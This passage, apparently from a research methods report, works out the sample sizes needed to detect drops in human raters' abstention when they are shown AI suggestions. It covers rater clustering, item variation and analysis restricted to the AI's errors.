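Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in abstention from 10 to 5 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

independent labels, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two abstention rates. A developer who already has many thousands of assisted labels needs only about 280 independent unassisted ones, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

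Labels from the same rater are not independent, since some people abstain much more than others. If each rater labels $m$ items and the correlation between those labels is $\rho$, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, as in the earlier formula for raters who share a critique. The next table assumes 40 items per rater.

| Correlation within a rater | Labels per group | Raters per group |
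|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1,270 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 2,110 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 3,790 | 95 |

Recruiting more raters helps more than giving each rater more items. With a correlation of 0.1, each group needs at least 43 raters, however many items each rater labels. Items vary as well, and researchers who reuse a few hard items can mistake the peculiarities of those items for an effect of AI. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for both kinds of variation when they calculated their standard errors.

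Splitting the results by whether the AI was right takes more data. If the AI is wrong on one item in ten, detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent in "cannot judge" answers on its errors alone requires about 4,300 independent labels per group. Detecting a collapse like the one in Project B would require about 240. A developer can reduce these numbers by including more of the AI's known errors, but raters who notice the extra errors may trust the suggestions less than they would at work.
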